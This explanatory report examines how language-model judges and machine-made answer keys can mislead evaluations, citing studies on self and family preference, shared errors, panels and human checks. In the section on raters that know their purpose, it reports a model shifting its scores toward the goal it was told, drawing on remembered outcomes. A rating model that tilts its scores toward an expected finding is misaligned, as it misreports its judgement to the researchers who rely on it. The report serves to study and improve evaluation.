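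| How the passages were ranked | Human judges | Gemini 1 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| By human labels | 0.892 | 0.896 | 0.864 |
| By Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.937 | 0.947 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro judged all seven model-based rankings better than the one based on human labels, although six of the seven used older models that were not Gemini. But grading by human labels is circular too, because a ranking sorted by those labels is bound to do well when they are also used to grade it. The experiment therefore shows that the winner depends on whose labels the researchers use, and that different models can agree with one another while disagreeing with people. Preferring the human labels takes a further argument, which is easy to make here because search engines are for people.

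Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, found a similar pattern with eight ranking models from three families. When each model acted as the judge, it put its own ranking first, its family's next, and the others last. Across families, models that do not reason before answering also favoured one another over a family that does.

### Judges that favour their relatives

In the search experiments, the judge and the ranker agreed about which documents were good. A judge can also favour text because of who wrote it. Researchers call this self-preference when the judge wrote the text and family preference when a related model did.

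Family preference is easy to mismeasure, because a judge may favour a related model's answers for being better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) to judge pairs of answers from all four, without any judge seeing its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the other judges gave them 42.1%. Both families therefore got a lift of 7.6 points from their own judge. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the other families is misleading, because Qwen's answers were strong and Yi's were weak. That comparison suggests a bias of 16 points for the Qwen judge (62.0% against 46.0%) and none for the Yi judge (49.7% against 50.1%).

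Measured this way, all four families showed a preference, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. Controlling for human opinions of the answers did not reduce it. Familiarity seems to explain part of the preference. On average, the judges assigned each token of a relative's text about twice the probability of a token from another family. Controlling for this difference shrank the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity was the cause.

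Language-model judges often, but not always, favor their own model family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to their own families but that Llama and Mistral judges did not, and that one small Llama model marked its own answers down. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite passages and found no sign that Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the rewritten versions as more relevant. Researchers therefore have to measure family preference for the models they use.

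Preference leakage is a related problem that begins in training. If a tested model was trained on text generated by the judge or a related model, it may pick up habits that the judge rates highly, even if different companies built the tested model and the judge. Awuni and colleagues cite other work on this but did not measure it themselves.

Impact scores are partly protected from bias toward familiar text. If one model wrote all six statements about the two flats and the rating model favours its style, that bias can inflate the scores of statements about both flats. The protection fails if different models wrote the statements for each flat, or if a judge grades advice that the tested models write in their own words. It also doesn't guard against shared opinions, since two models can overrate the same commute regardless of who wrote the statement about it.

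### A model that scores its own survey answers

Researchers sometimes use language models to imitate people answering a survey. The model writes an answer in words, and then the same model or a related one converts it to a number from 1 to 5. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, compares this to a student grading his own exam. Giving a response and scoring it should be independent steps, because when one model does both, agreement between the words and the number shows that the model is coherent, but not that a person would have chosen that number. The same limit applies when a model writes "ten-minute walk to work" and then scores it +4.

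Vera Pichardo tested the argument by having Claude Haiku 4.5 write 345 answers, each meant to express a particular rating. Claude recovered the intended rating from 73% of the answers, and GPT-4o, from a different company, recovered it from 75%. The two models gave the same rating to 86% of the answers, but if their errors had been independent, they could have agreed on at most about 62%. Both models may have misread the same answers in the same way, or Claude may sometimes have written an answer that sounded like a 3 instead of the intended 4, and both models read it correctly. In either case, GPT-4o was hardly more independent as a rater than Claude, despite coming from another company.

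Claude matched the expected rating for 87% of 69 answers written by people and for a smaller share of its own text, so the results don't show that it rated its own text too favorably. Vera Pichardo also compared the models with a method that measures how similar an answer is to a sample answer for each rating. The models' errors varied only about a quarter as much as that method's, which Pichardo reads as artificial precision. But small errors can also come from accurate rating, and the similarity method matched the expected rating for only 65% of the human answers. A single researcher assigned the expected ratings, so it is hard to tell how much of the models' precision is real.

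### Tests that are valid but easier

Circularity can enter through the questions even if people supply the answers. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests that crowdworkers had written. CondaQA is about what follows from negated statements, and DROP is about quantities. After several rounds of prompt revision, 72.8% of the generated questions for CondaQA and 88.7% of those for DROP followed the original guidelines. The model also made small edits to passages and questions to change the answers. Language researchers who compared the generated material with the crowdworkers' often preferred the generated material because it followed the instructions more closely.

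Three people then answered each generated question, and Gill and colleagues kept only the questions on which at least two of them agreed. The table gives the accuracy of five models on CondaQA questions from each source.

| Tested model | Written by people | Written by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| o3-mini | 72.4% | 83.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7% | 76.3% |
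| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 84.1% |

GPT-4o moved from last place to first. On DROP, all five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions, but their order stayed the same. Llama was an exception to the general pattern, as it gained almost nothing on the CondaQA questions and became less likely to answer all the versions of a question correctly.

GPT-4 Turbo gained only three points on CondaQA, and three other models gained more, so a model doing well on its own test can't be the whole explanation. Gill and colleagues suggest that generated questions may follow regular patterns or lack the variety that people bring. The original CondaQA questions were also much longer. A model asked for facts about flats may similarly produce statements that are plainly good or bad, whereas a tenant reading a real advertisement has to work out that a "lively" street is noisy. Checking that each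 statement is realistic and clear wouldn't reveal that the task was easier than the real decision.

### When the rater knows what its scores are for

A model can also shift its scores towards the result a researcher is looking for. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls with investors and rate each company's outlook from −1 to 1. They used two prompts, identical except that one included a sentence telling the model that the score would later help predict the company's monthly stock return.

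Each month, the researchers sorted the companies by score and compared the returns of the top fifth with those of the bottom fifth. The model's training data ended in October 2023. For months before that date, the top fifth returned 1.552 percentage points more than the bottom fifth with the extra sentence and 1.069 more without it. For later months, the two figures were nearly the same, at 2.269 and 2.239.

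Cao and colleagues conclude that the extra sentence led the model to draw on what it had learned in training about how those companies later performed. If the sentence had helped the model read the transcripts better, the advantage should have continued after the cutoff. In a stricter test, where each forecast used only earlier data, the scores from the prompt with the extra sentence became worse than the others after the cutoff. A researcher with data only from before the cutoff would have thought the sentence was an improvement.

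A rating model has no memory of how an invented tenant's year turned out, so the result doesn't apply directly. It could still adjust its scores to an expected finding. If the prompt says the scores will be used to test whether advisers hide drawbacks, the model might rate drawbacks as more serious, and omitting them would then look more harmful. The prompt should therefore describe the tenant's goal but not the researcher's. A simple check is to score a sample of statements with and without a sentence about the study and compare the results.

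### When a model's own decision is a fair reference

A shared source is not always a fault. If a researcher wants to know whether a short summary leads a particular model to the decision it would make after reading everything, the right reference is that model's own fully informed decision rather than another model's.

1. The question is how one particular judge decides, given its own goals and priorities.
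2. The judge reads all the information and chooses. This is its full-information decision.
3. The same judge reads only the summary and chooses again.
4. If the two choices match, the summary has preserved the judge's decision.

In an example from Hudson and colleagues, a manager decides whether to replace an old software system. She values the possible outcomes at 10 for exceeding the target, 9 for meeting it, 5 for a minor failure and 0 for a major one. The probabilities of these outcomes are 0.05, 0.65, 0.25 and 0.05 for the old system, and 0.45, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.20 for the new one. If a report combines several outcomes, she treats them as equally likely, and if there is a tie, she keeps the old system. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives the following totals.

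| What the report distinguishes | Old system | New system | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four outcomes | 7.60 | 7.45 | Old |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | 7.90 | 7.38 | Old |
| Success, failure | 7.40 | 7.75 | New |
| Nothing | 6.00 | 6.00 | Old |

The manager makes the same decision as she would with full information if the report separates minor from major failures, but not if it combines them. Even a report that distinguishes no outcomes leads her to the full-information decision, because she keeps the old system by default. So a match can occur when the summary contains nothing useful to the judge. Hudson and colleagues also define a stricter standard, under which no further detail would change the decision. The report with three outcomes meets this standard, but the one that distinguishes none doesn't, because learning the chances of success and failure would make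 the manager switch.

Neither standard shows that the decision was right. Suppose the manager is too afraid of major failures, and a major failure should count as 2 instead of 0. With all four outcomes, the old system would then total 7.70 and the new one 7.85, so she ought to replace the old system. The report with three outcomes still preserved her decision, but the decision was a mistake. To conclude that a preserved decision was right, a researcher must also assume that the judge chooses well when it has all the information. Comparing the judge with itself can't support that assumption.

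The narrower claim also depends on what information the researcher supplied and how consistently the judge chooses. If no statement mentions that Flat A is damp, the decision based on "all the information" ignores the damp too. If a random 10% of the judge's choices depart from its usual one, two readings of the same full text will lead to the same choice only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so a summary that matches the full-text choice 80% of the time has lost very little.

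The reference must also be the judge's actual choice, not a total of its impact scores, since the two can differ. Freedman and Toni suggest treating such scores as a stable starting point that people can contest, not as a direct view of the model's priorities.

### Another rater, a stronger rater or a panel

If the claim is that one flat is better for the tenant, having a different model rate the statements prevents the tested model from grading itself, but the survey experiment and the search studies both suggest that unrelated models can share many errors. With Awuni and colleagues' method, researchers can make several answer keys using raters from different companies and compare how the tested model does under each. If it does better under the key from its own family than under the others, and rival models don't do better under that key, it is probably benefiting from a shared source.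 This check can't detect errors that all the raters share.

A stronger rater makes fewer errors for a tested model to repeat, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the reference is right on 90% of tasks, an independent model that is also right on 90% agrees with it on 82%. A worse model that is right on only 80%, but repeats all of the reference's errors, agrees with it on 90%. Balog and colleagues' results suggest that better judges are not necessarily fairer. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched individual human labels more closely than Gemini 1 Pro did. Yet on the 2019 queries it rated the Gemini ranking 0.083 higher than the human one, compared with 0.041 for Gemini 1 Pro, and the gap was also wider on the 2020 queries.

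A panel of raters helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If three raters are each right on 80% of tasks and their errors are independent, the majority is right on about 90%. If each is still right on 80%, but all three are wrong together on 10% of tasks and their other errors are independent, the majority is right on about 87%, and most of the remaining errors are shared. Faggioli and colleagues expected shared errors, since many language models learn from very similar collections of web text. Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, collected 42 sets of relevance labels that eight teams had made with different models and prompts. Many of the sets produced consistent rankings of search systems, although some gave higher relevance labels than others. That consistency could come from correct labels or from shared errors.

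The choice of panel members matters too. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, changing the panel's members altered 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a panel balanced across model families. A common rule bars judges from rating models made by their own company. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, found that judges did favour their own company's models, but that this rule creates a new distortion. Suppose two companions both deserve a 7, and one of the three judges is harsh and gives everyone a 6. The companion made by the harsh judge's company is rated only by the two fair judges and averages 7. The other, made by a fair judge's company, is rated by the harsh judge and one fair judge and averages 6.5.

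*CompanionBench* avoids this by keeping every rating and estimating how harsh each judge is across all the models. It treats each rating as the sum of the model's quality, the judge's harshness and random error. This corrects for a judge that is harsh to every model and reduces the effect of favouritism, but it can't remove a mistake that all the judges share, such as overrating the commute.

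## Checking scores and answers against people

Comparing models with each other can't reveal a mistake they all make, so researchers also have to ask people. They can ask four things.

1. Are the statements sensible? People judge whether each one is realistic, clear and relevant to the choice.
2. Do the scores match human scores? People score the same statements for the same tenant, against the same baseline.
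3. Do people choose the reference answer? People see the two flats without any scores and pick one.
4. Do the tested models rank in the same order? Researchers grade the models once with the machine-made answer key and once with people's answers.

Passing one of these checks doesn't imply passing the next. All six statements about Flat A and Flat B are sensible, but their scores may still be wrong. Even small errors in the scores can reverse a 1-point lead. And if people choose the reference answer in 80 of 100 pairs, the tested models may still be ranked in the wrong order, because a model that repeats the reference's mistakes in the other 20 gets credit for them.

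If the answer key's mistakes are random, they lower every good model's result, but the better models still tend to rank higher, even when many of the key's answers are wrong.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which a model and a person agree, but it overstates how well the model judges when one answer is much more common than the other. If a person calls 90 out of 100 statements relevant and a model calls all 100 relevant, they agree on 90%, even though the model hasn't separated relevant statements from irrelevant ones.

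Cohen's kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, as in the example, and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of raters, and can treat the gap between a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than the gap between a 1 and a 5. For scores, researchers often use a rank correlation, such as the Kendall's tau used in the search studies, which compares only the order of the items.

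None of these statistics has a value that is good enough for every purpose. Researchers usually compare a model's score with the human ceiling, which is the level of agreement between people. If two people give a statement the same label 70% of the time, a model that matches one of them 68% of the time does about as well as a person. The same 68% would be poor if people agreed 95% of the time. To measure the ceiling, researchers need at least two people per item. They should also ask the same person some questions twice, because otherwise they can't tell whether people disagree because they want different things or because they weren't paying attention.

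A model's scores can also correlate highly with people's even when the model fails on the choices that matter. Suppose people and a model both score the flats in six pairs. The table shows how much higher each scores the first flat than the second.

| Pair | Lead according to people | Lead according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | −5 | −5 |
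| 6 | −6 | −6 |

The two columns correlate at 0.97, but nearly all of that correlation comes from the four easy pairs. The model picks the wrong flat in both close pairs, so researchers should report agreement separately for narrow and wide margins.

Pooling good and bad material can have the same effect. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026), three language models scored test tasks for customer-service chatbots on criteria such as whether the expected behaviour fits the company's policy. One person rated 50 of the tasks, and these ratings correlated with the models' scores at between 0.32 and 0.67. The tasks came from benchmarks written by five models, ranging from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-5.4. A judge that could tell hopeless tasks from decent ones would get a respectable correlation on such a mixture, even if it couldn't rank two decent tasks. Someone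 choosing between two decent benchmarks needs the correlation within each one.

### How little 50 items establish

Suppose people choose the reference answer in 80% of the pairs they see. An approximate 95% interval for the share they would choose over all such pairs is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed share and n is the number of pairs.

| Pairs checked | 95% interval around 80% |
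|---|---|
| 20 | 62% to 98% |
| 50 | 69% to 91% |
| 100 | 72% to 88% |
| 400 | 76% to 84% |
| 1,000 | 78% to 82% |

If people check only 50 pairs, the share of all pairs in which they would reject the key's answer could be anywhere from 9% to 31%. Checking 100 pairs still leaves a range of 16 points, and two tested models often differ by only a few points. Estimating the share to within 5 points either way takes about 250 pairs.

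The estimate is less precise for close pairs. If only 20 of the 100 pairs have a narrow margin and people choose the reference answer in 12 of them, the interval runs from 39% to 81%, so the study couldn't rule out that the key does worse than a coin toss on close choices.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Pairs from the same pool share statements, so one badly scored statement can affect many of them. Similarly, if one person misunderstood the instructions, the mistake can affect all her ratings. A study with 200 pairs may therefore provide much less evidence than the table suggests, and it helps to add statements and people as well as pairs.

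### Whom to ask, and what to show them

The best people to ask depend on what the answer key is meant to show. If Flat A is marked correct because tenants on a budget would choose it, the researcher should ask tenants on a budget. They can still misjudge their own priorities, as the gap between what people state and what they choose shows, so it is better to have them choose between flats as well as score statements.

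Experts are more useful for facts that tenants may not know. A surveyor can predict what a damp wall will do to a flat over two winters, but has no special authority on how much the tenant should mind.

Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, are cheap to hire and easy to find. But they have to imagine the tenant, and a 25-year-old may not give much thought to stairs. Researchers can reduce this problem by selecting which crowdworkers take part. In their study of life choices, discussed below, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues weighted their online sample to match the American population on age, gender, race, education and income.

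Raters shouldn't see the model's score before giving their own. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, warns that people who review a machine's proposal tend to approve it, especially under time pressure. A tenant who is shown "fourth floor without a lift: −2" and asked whether the score looks right will probably say yes, and might have said yes to −3 too. The study would then report high agreement because of how it asked the question.

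Ratings that people make without a model's help have problems too. Dietz points out that unaided raters tire, miss details and change their standards as they go, particularly when they have to sum up something complicated in one number. She proposes that people first mark what matters to them in some examples and sort it into what a good answer must have, should have or should avoid. A model may then tidy their wording and search for matches, but it may not add anything to the list. For the flats, tenants could mark up a few real advertisements, and a model could find the statements in the pool that correspond to what they marked. Dietz describes a prototype and doesn't test whether it produces better labels. Still, the procedure is easy to copy, since it only requires people to record their judgements before the model is used.

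When people disagree, researchers often record only the majority answer and discard the split. Suppose 60% of all tenants would choose Flat A and a researcher asks seven of them at random. The majority of the seven will favour Flat B about 29% of the time, and the resulting label will be indistinguishable from a unanimous one. It is better to report how many people chose each flat and to analyse the divided pairs separately.

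Raters may split because they pictured different tenants, in which case the description needs more detail. They may also have been careless, which a repeated question can reveal. Or they may have understood the question and wanted different things. If so, the pair has no answer that is correct for everyone, and a vote can't produce one.

### The objection that human labels are noisy too

If people tire, drift and disagree, it isn't obvious why a model should have to agree with them. Hansen (2026) makes this objection in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, noting that human labels suffer from subjectivity, inattention and burnout. She also cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers use language models to do their tasks, so checking a model against those workers would partly mean checking it against another model. Researchers often average several people's labels to cancel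 their errors, but Hansen notes that this works only if there are many raters and their errors fall evenly on both sides of the truth. If all the raters picture a young and healthy tenant, they will underrate the importance of stairs, and adding more raters like them won't correct the error.

Hansen proposes a check that needs no human labels. A model labels a text, for instance as positive or negative, and then writes new texts from the label alone. If these resemble the original closely enough, the label passes. As safeguards, the model must give a text written from a label that same label, and texts written from different labels must differ. Hansen identifies one kind of error that the check would miss. If the model swaps positive and negative both when it labels texts and when it writes them, the two mistakes cancel out. She considers this very unlikely.

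The method suits qualities that are in the text, such as tone, but an impact score also depends on the tenant and the alternative. Nobody could reconstruct "Ten-minute walk to work" from a score of +4, because "Rent 15% lower" also scores +4.

The objection itself also has a good reply, because researchers can measure human noise and reduce it. Abdel Haq and colleagues received 3,746 completed surveys and threw out 696, most because the respondent had spent less than 30 seconds on a choice and the rest because of signs of AI use. They also repeated a question four weeks later to see how often people contradicted themselves. Truly random noise lowers every reasonably good model's agreement with people, so it makes differences between models harder to see but doesn't favour the model that made the answer key.

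The objection is strongest where people may get a fact wrong. If the question is what tenants want, their answers are the main evidence, and a model's steadier answer isn't a more accurate measure of what they want. Hansen herself cites economists who recommend comparing models with human labels, which can also help correct the models' errors.

### Whether the scenarios make sense

Generated scenarios usually do well on this check. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) tested how models behave when a company rule conflicts with a business goal. In one scenario, a large client will cancel its contract unless the company builds a custom feature, which the rules forbid. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 200 basic scenarios about hiring, customer support, advertising and finance, and five variants of each that add a reason to break the rule, such as a personal bonus. Human reviewers rejected or rewrote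 the weak ones.

Three crowdworkers then rated all 1,200 scenarios from 1 to 5.

| Question | Average rating | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Is it realistic? | 4.34 | 0.78 |
| Is it clear? | 4.23 | 0.70 |
| Is it a real dilemma? | 3.83 | 0.64 |

People agreed least about whether a scenario was a dilemma. Of the questions they answered, this one comes closest to measuring how near the options are in value, which a researcher needs to know when setting the margin of a choice task.

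The ratings don't show what anyone would do in these situations, so Kawarada and colleagues ran a separate study with different people. For each scenario, seven crowdworkers with work experience decided whether to follow the rule, break it or pass the decision to a superior. Hidden instructions to pick a certain answer identified those who weren't reading. Advanced models mostly followed the same patterns as people, except that people often broke the rule for a personal reward and the models did not. An answer key made by a model would have marked many of these people wrong, but neither the quality ratings nor a count of choices can settle whether they were, because that is a moral question.

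Other validation studies involve no people. In *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models*, Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026) generated 4,238 business scenarios at three levels of complexity and had five raters judge a sample. The raters' agreement looks almost too good. On the 44 scenarios for which all five gave usable ratings, their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.997, where 1 means complete agreement on the numbers, and a kappa of 0.971 for the level of complexity.

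The five raters were language models: GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek Chat V3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick. Doleh and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among them shows consistency, not correctness against a human standard. Scenario length might account for part of the agreement. The study also scored complexity with a fixed formula, and those scores correlated with word count at 0.91 overall and at 0.86 among scenarios with the same intended level. Raters who judged complexity largely by length would agree closely with one another. A person might find a short choice between two job offers harder than a long one about office supplies, but the study could not detect this.

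### Whether importance labels match

The TREC 2024 search evaluation offers one of the better comparisons between human and machine judgements of importance. In one of its tasks, systems searched a large collection of web pages and wrote an answer to a query. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o list the facts a good answer should contain and label each one "vital" or "okay". An answer's main score is the share of the vital facts it fully states.

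Human assessors did the same job, editing a list drafted by GPT-4o for 36 queries (about an hour per query) and writing the list themselves for another 20 (about two and a half hours per query). They also checked by hand which facts each answer contained.

| | Assessors edited a draft | Assessors wrote the list |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that people labelled vital | 61% | 59% |
| Facts that GPT-4o labelled vital, same queries | 66% | 70% |
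| Kendall's tau between the rankings of 45 submissions | 0.89 | 0.73 |

GPT-4o labelled a somewhat larger share of facts "vital" than people did. But these percentages don't measure agreement on individual facts, because the people and the model were labelling different lists.

The rankings agreed well, since a tau of 0.89 means that the two methods put about 94% of all pairs of submissions in the same order. But when Pradeep and colleagues ranked the submissions separately for each query, the average tau was only 0.36 to 0.54, depending on the measure and the kind of list. At 0.36, the two methods disagree about roughly a third of the pairs. Much of this disagreement disappears in the overall ranking because the mistakes on different queries favour different submissions and largely cancel out. An answer key for flats could likewise rank ten advisers correctly while being wrong about many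 of the flats.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from deciding which facts matter. When the assessors controlled the list of facts and its labels, and GPT-4o only checked which facts each answer contained, the average tau for single queries rose from 0.49 to 0.66. This is a concern for impact scores, because they rely on the model to decide what matters.

People may also follow a machine's draft. The rankings agreed more closely when assessors had edited GPT-4o's list than when they had written their own. Part of the gap comes from the smaller number of queries behind the assessors' own lists, since the tau for edited lists falls to 0.83 when only 20 queries are counted. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that anchoring on the draft could explain the rest. They don't know how closely two assessors would have agreed with each other, so GPT-4o's agreement with assessors can't be compared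 with agreement between people.

A second study does compare labels one by one. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests systems that write the related-work section of a research paper. A system gets credit for citing important references, and a model decides which references are important. To check the model's judgements, 11 doctoral students in computer science supplied more than 300 annotations of several kinds. For the references, each student chose a paper whose related work they felt comfortable judging, then named at least six essential references and at least six non-essential ones.

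| | Model: important | Model: not important |
|---|---|---|
| People: important | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| People: not important | 9.8% | 40.2% |

The model's ratings matched the students' on 65.9% of the references. Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.659 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.32. The model missed almost half of the references that the students considered important. The students agreed with 72% of the model's "important" ratings.

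Patel and colleagues describe the overall results as promising, and argue that a model that labels too few references as important only makes the benchmark conservative. That is reasonable if the references the model misses are similar to those it finds. But if the model tends to miss older work, for example, a system that is good at citing older work will get no credit for it and may rank too low.

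The sample is also small. With about 130 labels, the 95% interval for the 65.9% figure is roughly 58% to 74%, and the real uncertainty is greater because each student supplied about a dozen labels. The same study reports higher agreement, 83.3%, on whether single facts are vital. All the percentages in that comparison are multiples of one twelfth, so they may be based on as few as 12 facts. In that case, 83.3% would be 10 out of 12, which is compatible with a true rate between about 55% and 95%.

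### Whether people make the same choices

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest direct comparisons of choices made by people and a language model. A research assistant wrote 28 short life stories, covering work, family, friendships and death. The researchers then randomly varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work, showed people two stories at a time, and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Their main analysis uses 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans. GPT-5.4 answered the same pairs before the human results were public, so it couldn't have memorised them.

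The table gives the chance of matching a random person's choice. The figures for GPT-5.4 follow from its correlations with people's choices, which were 0.33 and 0.36.

| Predictor | Matches the person's choice |
|---|---|
| Another person | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
| The same person four weeks later | 74% |

GPT-5.4 therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person did, which is the usual sense of beating the human ceiling. Its accuracy was still below the 74% rate at which people agreed with themselves.

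GPT-5.4 matched more of people's choices when it reasoned first, but its trade-offs were further from theirs. The researchers calculated how much income people would give up for a longer life, and did the same for the model. The model's direct answers implied a value for longevity, relative to income, about 45% higher than people's, a gap that could be due to chance. With reasoning, the implied value was more than twice people's, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Impact scores are supposed to express trade-offs, and a researcher who checked only the choices would have preferred the version whose trade-offs were worse.

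Story order also affected the choices. People slightly favoured the story they saw first, while GPT-5.4, when it answered directly, favoured the second, with a bias about five times as strong. If each pair were shown in only one order, the model's bias would affect the answer key.

The shopping study by Sun and colleagues found a similar split between choices and weights. It tested a theory that people care less about price and more about quality when they think of a purchase as a treat. The models' choices fit this pattern. All 12 models chose the better, more expensive product more often when the shopper's situation suggested a treat than when it suggested a routine purchase, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it.

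The price and quality weights behind the models' choices usually didn't both shift the way people's do. Sun and colleagues estimated how sensitive ten of the models were to price and quality under five descriptions of the shopper's situation. Both sensitivities shifted in the human direction in 26% of the combinations of model and description, only one did in 62%, and neither did in 12%. If each shift were a coin toss, both would go in the human direction 25% of the time, and neither would another 25% of the time. Overall, the models did only slightly better than that.

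Nobody asked people these questions. The "human pattern" in this comparison comes from the theory and from earlier experiments with different products and wording, so some of the mismatch could arise because people would not follow the theory when asked about these particular fishing reels and kitchen knives. The life-stories study is stronger evidence about people because the people and the model answered the same questions.

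A third comparison is less favorable to the models. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models a real survey respondent's characteristics, such as age, education and region, and had them predict that person's answers. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama. Ten questions came from a survey of American attitudes and sixteen from a survey of values in 63 countries. The main baseline was a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among other people with the same characteristics.

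On American attitudes, the lookup table was right 58.9% of the time. The best model tied with it, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2%. On the international survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and the models were 11 to 22 percentage points worse. The models still did worse than the table when near misses were given credit.

The models' answers were also stereotyped. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The larger models were no better. A rating model might stereotype a tenant in the same way. If the prompt mentions that she is a student, the model may give the quiet street a low score, as if all students cared about nightlife and didn't mind noise.

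### Why averages can be right and individuals wrong

The life-stories study and the survey study seem to disagree about whether models can predict people, but they compare models with different baselines. One uses another person's choice, and the other uses a lookup table built from thousands of answers. Another person's choice is easier to beat because it reflects that person's mistakes and unusual tastes, which the table leaves out.

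Suppose 71% of people choose the first of two lives and 29% choose the second. One person's choice correctly predicts another's when both are in the majority or both are in the minority, which happens 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.29 = 59% of the time. A method that always predicts the majority's choice does better, at 71%, without using any information about the individual, but it is still wrong about 29% of people.

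Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate the 71% as an average for their stories. By their calculations, people choose as if at random about 30% of the time. When people choose by preference, an average of 80% share the majority's preference and 20% have the opposite one, so the result is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. GPT-5.4's 66% and 68% are therefore close to the most a model could score by knowing the majority's preference. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified that preference in 86% of pairs when answering directly and in 92% when reasoning first, though each figure has a standard error of about 12 points.

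The highest achievable accuracy thus depends on what the predictor could know. A predictor that knew each person's true preference would match about 85% of their choices and miss the rest only because people make mistakes. Getting from 71% to 85% requires knowing the individual, and the models made little progress on this. When Abdel Haq and colleagues told GPT-5.4 about a respondent's age, gender and family, and her answers to eight questions about money, work and risk, its predictions didn't meaningfully improve.

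The answers of groups are much easier to predict. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to estimate what share of people would give each answer, instead of picking one, most of the estimates were close to the real distributions, especially for the American survey. A researcher who wants to know how tenants in general would choose could therefore ask the rating model what percentage would take Flat A and check that percentage against a sample of tenants.

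People who disagree with the majority matter more when the choice is for a single tenant. If people divided over flats as they did over the life stories, a key that always matched the majority's preference would agree very closely with the average but still be wrong for one tenant in five.

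## Correcting the scores, or replacing them

A researcher whose answer key is wrong for one tenant in five can still use it by estimating how much its errors distort the results and adjusting for them. Alternatively, the researcher can build tasks whose answers don't depend on impact scores.

### Undoing the key's errors

Suppose the key is right with probability q, the tested model is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. On two-option tasks, the observed agreement is then a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Solving for p gives

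p = (a + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

For the model that matched an 80% accurate key on 74% of tasks, the formula gives (0.74 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.9, the model's true accuracy. For the exact copy of the key, a is 1 and the formula gives 1.33. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so either the errors aren't independent or the researcher has underestimated q. The same is true whenever agreement is above q, because the formula then gives a value above 1.

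Shared errors are harder to notice when there are fewer of them. The model that was right on 80 tasks out of 100, and shared eight errors with the key, agreed with it on 76%. From that agreement, the formula gives a believable but wrong accuracy of 93%. The formula is also sensitive to q, which has to come from human answers. If q is really 0.75 instead of 0.8, an agreement of 74% means an accuracy of 98%.

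Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a more general version:

p = (a + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of the model's right choices that the key marks right, and q₀ is the share of its wrong choices that the key marks wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies this formula as the classic way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. For the model with eight shared errors, the key approves 68 of the 80 right choices and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so q₁ is 0.85 and q₀ is 0.6. The formula then gives 0.36 / 0.45 = 0.8, which matches the model's true share of right choices. The key approves every choice the exact copy makes, right or wrong, so its marks give no information about how often the copy is right. In that case q₁ is 1 and q₀ is 0, and the formula becomes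 zero divided by zero.

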